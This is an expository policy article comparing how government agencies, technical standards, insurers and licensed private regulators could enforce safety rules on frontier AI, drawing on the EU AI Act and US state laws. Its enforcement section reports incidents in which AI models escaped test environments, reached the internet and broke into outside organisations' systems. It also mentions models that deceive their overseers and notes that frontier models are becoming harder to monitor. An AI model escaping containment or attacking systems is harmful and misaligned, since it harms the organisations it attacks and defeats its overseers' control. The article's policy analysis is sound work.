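# Regulatory markets, insurance, government regulation and technical standards compared as ways to enforce safety rules on frontier AI

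## What enforcement involves and how the four frameworks divide the work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon, and one that escapes human control by deceiving the people in charge of it. The definition covers possible dangers because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it, so a law that required proof of danger would take effect late. Lawmakers tend to use something they can measure in advance, usually the computing power used in training.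 The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and then sorts developers by revenue and spending.

Several jurisdictions now have safety rules for frontier AI models, or bills that would create them. An enforcement framework sets a rule, checks whether developers follow it, and attaches a consequence to breaking it. Without the checks and consequences, a rule changes little. Four kinds of framework are under consideration for frontier AI: regulation by a government agency, technical standards, liability insurance, and the regulatory market, in which developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators licensed by the state. They differ mainly in who does which of these tasks, so a fair comparison has to start by considering each task separately.

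### Why developers may take too little care

Developers have reasons to be careful even without outside rules. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present made-up claims as fact. Unreliable models put off customers in high-stakes fields like finance, so a firm that solved the problem would win business, and firms spend heavily on trying. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he states that it did not fund the research.) He argues more generally that market pressure discourages accidents that hurt customers but does much less to prevent those that hurt bystanders, especially when they are rare and very large.

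The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes the same gap as a market failure. When a model helps someone produce fake intimate images of a real person, the harm falls on the victim and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Developers also know far more than outsiders about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up in training, and the results of internal tests. The leading companies have internal models that are more capable than the ones the public can use. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As a result, customers, courts and regulators have trouble telling careful developers from careless ones, and careful developers get less credit than they should.

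Competition also discourages caution. A company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Trout counts this among several distortions that lead developers to take too little care over catastrophic risks, because preventing a disaster that may never happen gives them no reliable edge over competitors. As evidence he cites press reports of rushed safety evaluations, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence doesn't establish how much care would be enough, and the survey records only opinions. The behaviour of the companies' own leaders is perhaps stronger evidence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in September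 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of rival firms soon voiced support. Amodei would have had little need to make this case to competitors if Anthropic could slow down alone without losing ground.

### The five steps

Enforcement starts before anyone is punished. Someone has to set the goal, write the technical rule, check whether developers follow it, impose a consequence when they do not, and revise the rule as the technology changes.

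*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) works through a case that illustrates the steps. (Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University; Jack Clark is at Anthropic, one of the developers that any such rule would bind.) Suppose the goal is that a frontier model should not make it easier for terrorists to produce biological weapons. Setting that goal is a decision about how much risk the public will accept, and it doesn't determine how to test a model. The technical rule must specify who will attack the model's safeguards, with what methods and for how long, and what result counts as a pass. Checking means running those tests on a particular model and interpreting the results honestly. The consequence might be a fine or a refusal to allow the model's release. The rule will soon need revision, because a test based on the strongest attacks known in spring may miss those invented by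 autumn.

The gap between the goal and the technical rule is unusually large in AI. Hadfield and Clark contrast AI with Canada's toy safety rules, under which a doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written anything as exact for what it means for an AI system to be "robust" or "explainable". They call this gap a technical deficit. China has gone further than most towards closing it by requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Compliance with this rule can be checked, but its effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown. Hadfield and Clark also worry about a democratic deficit. If private engineers fill in the technical rule, they may end up making political choices,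 such as what counts as fair treatment, for which voters cannot hold them to account.

### Who does what in each framework

In government regulation, the legislature sets a goal, and a public agency writes detailed requirements, demands information, inspects, and penalises violations. Anderljung and colleagues list the usual penalties as publishing the names of offenders, fining them, shutting them out of the market, and revoking a licence where the law requires one. Licensing has the advantage of applying before release, whereas a fine comes after a breach. In practice, agencies often hand part of the rule-writing back to industry. Hadfield and Clark observe that most Western AI regulation so far directs firms to assess their own risks and plan how to manage them.

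A technical standard is a written specification, usually produced by a committee, against which someone can check a product or a company's practices. This check is called conformity assessment, and either the company or an outside body can do it. Industry experts do most of the drafting, and many of them work for the companies that will use the standard. A standard has no penalty of its own, so a company that ignores one may lose a certificate or a customer, but anything stronger has to come from elsewhere, typically from a law that grants a presumption of conformity. Under that presumption, a company that meets the standard is taken to comply with the law until someone shows otherwise.

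The regulatory market puts private firms between the government and the developer. The government sets outcomes, licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes, and requires every developer to hire one of them. The private regulator chooses the methods, monitors the developer, and can collect fines if the government authorises it to. The government audits the private regulators by results, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fall short. Developers may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and convenience. The threat of losing their licences is supposed to keep them from competing on leniency.

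Liability insurance relies on courts to make developers pay for certain harms. A developer buys cover against that liability, which gives the insurer a financial stake in how the developer behaves. Trout lists ways the insurer can influence that behavior: charging each customer according to its risk, leaving part of every loss with the customer, monitoring, attaching conditions to cover, refusing to insure, and refusing to pay. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. The net regulatory effect of insurance is the reduction in harm that remains after subtracting moral hazard. Scholars agree that this effect is sometimes positive but disagree about how often.

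| Step | Government regulation | Technical standards | Regulatory market | Liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Legislature | Legislature, or the committee itself if the standard is voluntary | Government, as a required outcome | Legislature and courts, through liability law |
| Write the technical rule | Agency, sometimes with plans from developers | Committee, mostly of industry experts | Private regulator | Insurer, as conditions of cover |
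| Check | Agency, or auditors acting for it | The developer itself or an outside certifier | Private regulator checks the developer; government checks the private regulator | Insurer, before selling cover and after a claim |
| Impose a consequence | Fines, orders, loss of licence | Loss of a certificate; more only if a law or contract adds it | Fines on the developer; loss of licence for the private regulator | Higher premiums, refused cover, unpaid claims; damages from a court |
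| Revise | Agency or legislature | Committee | Private regulators revise methods; government revises outcomes | Insurer, when the policy comes up for renewal |

All four frameworks depend on the state. Standards get their force from law, insurers depend on courts to make those who cause harm pay for it, and a regulatory market needs a government willing to revoke licences. None of the private frameworks can therefore make up for a weak state, although each may let a state with few experts of its own do more.

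### When a penalty is large enough

The classical account of why anyone obeys a rule goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. As *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises it, rational actors comply when the expected penalty exceeds what they would gain by breaking the rule. For a developer, the gain is the cost it avoids. Write c for the cost of compliance, q for the chance that someone detects a breach and penalises it, and F for the penalty. The developer complies if

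c ≤ q × F

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million and a developer that leaves it out has a 40% chance of being caught. If the maximum penalty is $365 million, the expected penalty is 0.4 × $365 million, or $146 million, so the developer saves $54 million on average by leaving the safeguard out. If the maximum is $900 million, the expected penalty is $360 million, and installing the safeguard is cheaper. At this rate of detection, the two options cost the same when the penalty is $500 million. If the penalty stayed at $365 million, better checking could also make the developer comply, by raising the chance of detection to about 55%.

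F includes more than fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for lost reputation, L, which makes the right-hand side q × (F + L). In the example above, $135 million of lost goodwill added to the $365 million fine would be just enough to make compliance worthwhile. Lost market access can cost more than either. A developer that earns $4 billion a year from a model loses $1 billion if an order keeps the model off the market for three months.

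The same book gives the example of a firm under India's data-protection law, for which the fine and reputational damage together are 35 times the cost of compliance. A joint probability of about 3% that a breach occurs and the authority detects it is then enough to make the firm comply. The book concludes that the authority's ability to detect breaches is what matters, since the fine is already large. The ratio is probably less favourable for frontier AI, because the cost of compliance includes weeks of delay as well as engineering, and in a race the delay may be the larger part.

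The formula assumes that the firm can pay F, which a judgment-proof firm (one without the assets to cover full damages) cannot. It also assumes that the developer decides purely by calculation, whereas *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* attributes to Tom Tyler the rival view that people obey mainly because they regard an authority as legitimate. Still, the formula helps show what each framework contributes. Legislatures can raise F, while inspectors and private regulators raise q. A clear standard can lower c, because developers no longer have to guess what the law requires, and it makes a breach easier to recognise. An insurer turns a distant and uncertain loss into a premium due this year.

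### What counts as doing well

A framework's effectiveness is the harm it prevents beyond what market pressure and existing liability law would prevent alone, and deterrence is only part of it. Certificates and published safety plans are not in themselves evidence of effectiveness. Effectiveness also has to cover tail risk, meaning very unlikely losses too large for any firm or insurer to pay. A framework might work well against frequent small accidents, which everyone learns from, but do nothing about an unprecedented disaster that would bankrupt anyone who could be fined for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world, which is why much of the argument has to rely on evidence from other industries.

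Cost to innovation covers the money and time spent on compliance, and the products and companies that never appear because of the rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider whose AI other firms build on. In this model, safety requirements and higher accident penalties can raise investment in safety, but an overly strict requirement may drive the provider out of the market. Because the model assumes perfect enforcement, it can help decide how strict a rule should be but not which framework should enforce it. Anderljung and colleagues add that a poorly designed rule can also burden safety research.

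Capture occurs when a rule-maker or checker comes to favour the interests of those it oversees. It can involve outright corruption, but Hadfield and Clark also name lobbying, campaign money, professional networks that industry and regulators share, and reliance on industry for information. Anderljung and colleagues emphasise expertise, since an agency that cannot evaluate a developer's claims has to take them on trust. Every framework in the table is vulnerable to some form of capture. The private regulator sells its services to the firms it judges, the insurer wants to keep its customers, and the standards committee draws on the industry's own staff. Capture can also favour some firms over others, as when the largest developers welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Critics of the September 2026 proposals to slow AI development warned that government intervention might mainly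 protect incumbents.

Speed of revision matters because the best models improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. For example, developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, and a computing threshold that defines frontier models by training alone does not account for this. However, quick revision also weakens protection from capture, because a body that can change a rule in a week can loosen it that fast under pressure from the firms it oversees.

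### Mixed systems

Pure examples of any one framework are hard to find. In American aviation, the government sets the safety goal, a private association called RTCA writes the detailed software standard, and the Federal Aviation Administration accepts that standard as a way to show compliance. The EU AI Act works similarly, and public authorities enforce it with fines. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

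*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills in Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also have the regulator license private verifiers to assess the largest developers, and would require developers to explain how they use widely accepted industry practices. The bill therefore draws on three of the frameworks in the table: government regulation, regulatory markets and technical standards.

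## Technical standards: how a written specification comes to bind a developer

Most technical standards start out voluntary, but a law, a customer or a court may later give them force. The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems and relies on standards for the technical detail. High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A frontier model doesn't count as high-risk merely because it is capable, though companies may build high-risk systems on top of one.

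The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures, records and assigned duties a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI.

### From request to certificate

EN 18286 began with a request from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies from 34 countries. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023, before the Act became law, and amended the request in 2025. CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. Its experts join through their national bodies and try to reach consensus in working groups. Seven Commission officials attend as observers who explain the law and comment on drafts, but don't write the text or vote on it. The Commission described the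 procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

Once a working group has a complete draft, the national bodies open it to public comment in the Enquiry stage. They normally hold a Formal Vote afterwards. EN 18286 entered its Enquiry on 30 October 2025 and finished the approval stage on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entries *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

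EN 18286 had no legal effect when it was published. The Commission first had to assess it against a checklist that includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. If a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and the citation creates the presumption of conformity. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This was more than three years after the original request. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

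The developer then compares its practices with the standard, corrects the gaps, and either declares conformity itself or hires an outside body to check. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may do this check themselves, with some biometric systems as the main exception. For international management standards, companies usually want a certificate from an outside auditor. The auditor reads the company's documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

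### How a voluntary text acquires force

The presumption of conformity is the strongest way a standard comes to bind a developer. It puts the burden of proof on the authority, though only for the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, but that takes more work and carries more legal risk, so most companies follow the standard.

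Legislatures can also refer to a standard by name. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following either ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Such a provision, called a safe harbour, protects companies that follow the standard without requiring anyone to follow it. California's 2025 frontier AI law refers to standards more weakly. It requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but not to meet any particular standard.

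Buyers can impose a standard without any new regulation. A 1995 federal law requires US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in place of their own where practical, including for purchases. A government department could therefore require a certificate of compliance from every company that bids to supply a model. Private contracts can also impose standards, as when Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created the security standard that shops must meet to accept card payments. The card companies can fine a shop's bank for violations, and the bank passes the fine on to the shop. An insurer may also make a standard a condition of cover. These methods work only if the buyer has bargaining power, and a customer who badly wants the best available model may not have much.

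Courts use standards as evidence of reasonable care. A developer sued for negligence can cite the standards it followed, and the claimant can cite any that the developer ignored, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case about barges lost in a storm, the tugs towing them had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can take less care than prudence requires. That rule matters for AI because the leading developers largely write their own safety practices and could otherwise define negligence for themselves.

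### Checking the process and checking the result

A management-system standard specifies how a company should organise its work, and a performance standard specifies a result that its product must reach. Canada's flammability rule for dolls is a performance standard, which an inspector can check with only a doll, a flame and a stopwatch. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess how its systems may affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds, but it lets the company decide how much risk to accept. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a process for handling risk, but it doesn't show how readily a particular Claude model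 would help a terrorist.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's rule on quality management, because the standard and the Act have basic differences in purpose and in how they define risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be good or bad for the organisation, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. This matters in practice because a risk can be small for a company and large for everyone else. JTC 21 therefore had to write a separate standard, EN 18286.

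Process standards are easier to write than performance standards when nobody knows what number to require. This probably helps explain why the first AI Act standard to be finished was about management. But a company can have good paperwork and a dangerous product. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants under a quality system that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved and regularly audited. The company filled many of the implants with industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

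One fraud doesn't show how well certification works on average. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar ones that did not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about consistent quality and only indirectly about safety, so a small effect on injuries is perhaps to be expected.

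The results for ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, are more encouraging. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed over 3,700 American facilities and found that joining the standard improved compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. It found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, after controlling for past emissions and past compliance. But *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that the environmental benefit depended on how thoroughly a facility put the standard into practice, which the certificate alone doesn't show.

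None of these researchers could assign certificates at random, so some of the measured benefit may come from better-run firms choosing to be certified. I would also hesitate to apply the pollution results to frontier AI.

American factories already faced emission limits, public reporting and government inspectors, so a certified plant was also held to outside measures, but few such measures exist for frontier AI.

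### What exists for frontier models

The closest thing to a European standard for frontier models is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to analyse risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. They also agree to decide what level of risk is acceptable, test their models, and report the results to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

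Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Act lets developers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Only a harmonised standard would bring the presumption of conformity. The Commission's 2025 request covers only high-risk systems, and its *General FAQ* also describes the standards in progress as being for high-risk requirements.

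The Code is mostly about process, since each developer sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. Commitment 8, for instance, covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT (the Commission department that includes the AI Office), lists four roles that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. Even a process rule can take a long time to become specific enough to check. Developers needed more clarity about what the commitment meant, and the report, which provides a detailed checklist, came out 15 months after the Code.

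American standards work is voluntary too. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and sets no pass mark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, comes closer to measuring results. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that, under a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The evaluation had no legal consequence for DeepSeek. A performance standard could use a test of this kind, but somebody would still have to decide what percentage is acceptable, and for which requests.

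### The late standards and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the AI Act standards by August 2025, a year before the high-risk duties were due to take effect. Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the two bodies told Euronews in 2025 that the work would run into 2026. About a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts that February and found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the way the standards fitted together, and the scope of each. If the standards arrived after the duties took effect, companies would have to obey the law without the method of compliance it was designed around.

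*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. A standard that got a positive result in the Enquiry could skip the Formal Vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. The Enquiry stayed open to everyone, but where the vote was skipped, comments would have to wait for the next version of the standard, so they would not change the text that companies first used.

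Under the Act, the Commission can also write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for the time being, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from the Swedish trade agency, warns that extending their use before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

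Instead, the Commission proposed to move the deadline. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other compliance tools. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that once the Commission confirmed that the tools were ready, stand-alone high-risk systems would have six months to comply and AI built into regulated products would have twelve. Even if the tools never came, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

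Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place, while the technology trade association CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Another problem was that the proposal would have let a slow committee postpone a law, and some committee members work for companies that the law binds.

Parliament approved fixed dates in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that these replaced the link to readiness. The Commission had proposed the same dates as the latest possible ones, so companies get the longest delay even if the standards arrive early. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites the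 late standards as a reason for the change. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, so faster drafting alone might not have kept the original timetable.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models (including frontier models), which had applied since August 2025. The AI Office's powers to enforce them also kept their start date of 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Developers could already use the Code to show compliance, so they could not make the same case for waiting. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

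CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks, with other standards to cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public had a right to know who was writing rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

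The Commission replied that it had no official figures on whom the experts represented. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. JTC 21's questionnaire, launched in March 2025, found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against domination by industry, because a questionnaire covers only those who answer it, and an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, the kind of client the complainant wanted consultants to disclose. A count of members also does not measure who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

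Some groups with other interests have substantial roles. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this work. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, for standards work of all kinds. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

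CEN and CENELEC answered that their rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, and that anyone can comment during the Enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, citing a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission, whose own expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, argued that the same rule in JTC 21 would shut out AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair argument against excluding people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain why their names and employers should be secret.

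The legal dispute was about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest required access to certain standards. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the rulings therefore don't extend to drafts and minutes. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers drafting documents. Access to finished standards is still not always free. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80.

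The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which the Commission is free to reject.

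The European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the proposal's main elements include new transparency and inclusivity requirements and provisions on common specifications. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on it.

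## Government regulation: legal duties, inspection, fines and orders

Unlike a standards committee, a government agency can impose fines and take products off the market if a law gives it the power. It also has milder tools.

The mildest legal instrument is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer to publish its safety plans or report its accidents. An information request goes further because the agency chooses the questions. If the law requires an audit, an outsider checks the developer's answers against its records and systems. Fines punish a breach, while an order can make the developer correct or withdraw a model. The most severe instrument bars a developer from releasing a model until the agency approves it.

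Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an agency should usually start with mild instruments and escalate when a company won't cooperate. Most companies then comply with little enforcement effort, and the agency can save its staff for the rest. The strategy works only if companies believe that the agency would use the harsher instruments.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

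The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. If the answers are inadequate, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers in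 it binding.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. So the AI Office needs technical staff, or outside experts, to test a model competently before it can make the developer reduce the risk. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, but the Commission would probably struggle to defend a recall in court without test results.

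Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If leaving out a safeguard would save it €200 million, complying would be cheaper only if it expected more than a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine. In practice, the chance of a fine would have to be higher, because the Commission must keep fines proportionate and take account of commitments under the Code of Practice.

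The same maximum fine applies to a developer that withholds information, misleads the Commission or refuses access to a model. Otherwise, a developer could hide evidence of a serious breach and face only a small fine for the concealment. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must give the developer a chance to respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

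### The first requests and what followed

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers were about to take effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). To learn about problems that a team this small would miss, the AI Office opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers and a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

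The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Until then its approach had been very cooperative, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

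Incidents over the summer gave the Commission specific cases to investigate. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of restricting or recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

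OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

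Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that the exemption covers the summer's incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers over a model begin only when the developer releases it, although a capable model can do damage before then.

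The Commission quickly began asking questions, but four months after gaining its powers it had not announced a fine or a recall. Uuk also describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers. It urged EU leaders to support using every available power, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU must be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

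### State laws in the United States

American frontier AI laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and summarize for the state any catastrophic risk they find in using their models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

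The duty to follow the published framework turns a company's own promises into legal obligations. California can enforce it without writing any technical rules. But a developer can protect itself by promising little or by writing a framework so vague that it is difficult to violate.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, but New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting most incidents and creates an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent third-party audits, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls the law's main distinguishing feature.

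| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Incident reports | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
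| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Required | Yes | Between $1 million and $3 million, the range Zweifel-Keegan gives for the state laws |

These penalties are tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Even a company certain to be caught would spend less by paying the fine than by paying for a $200 million safeguard. The laws may influence companies more through publicity. A missed promise or an unreported incident can embarrass a company, and it gives claimants evidence in court. California also protects employees who report dangers, which makes it more likely that someone outside the company will learn of them.

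A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would allow federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models, so the states' role could shrink just as their laws take effect.

### CAISI and the withdrawal of Claude Fable

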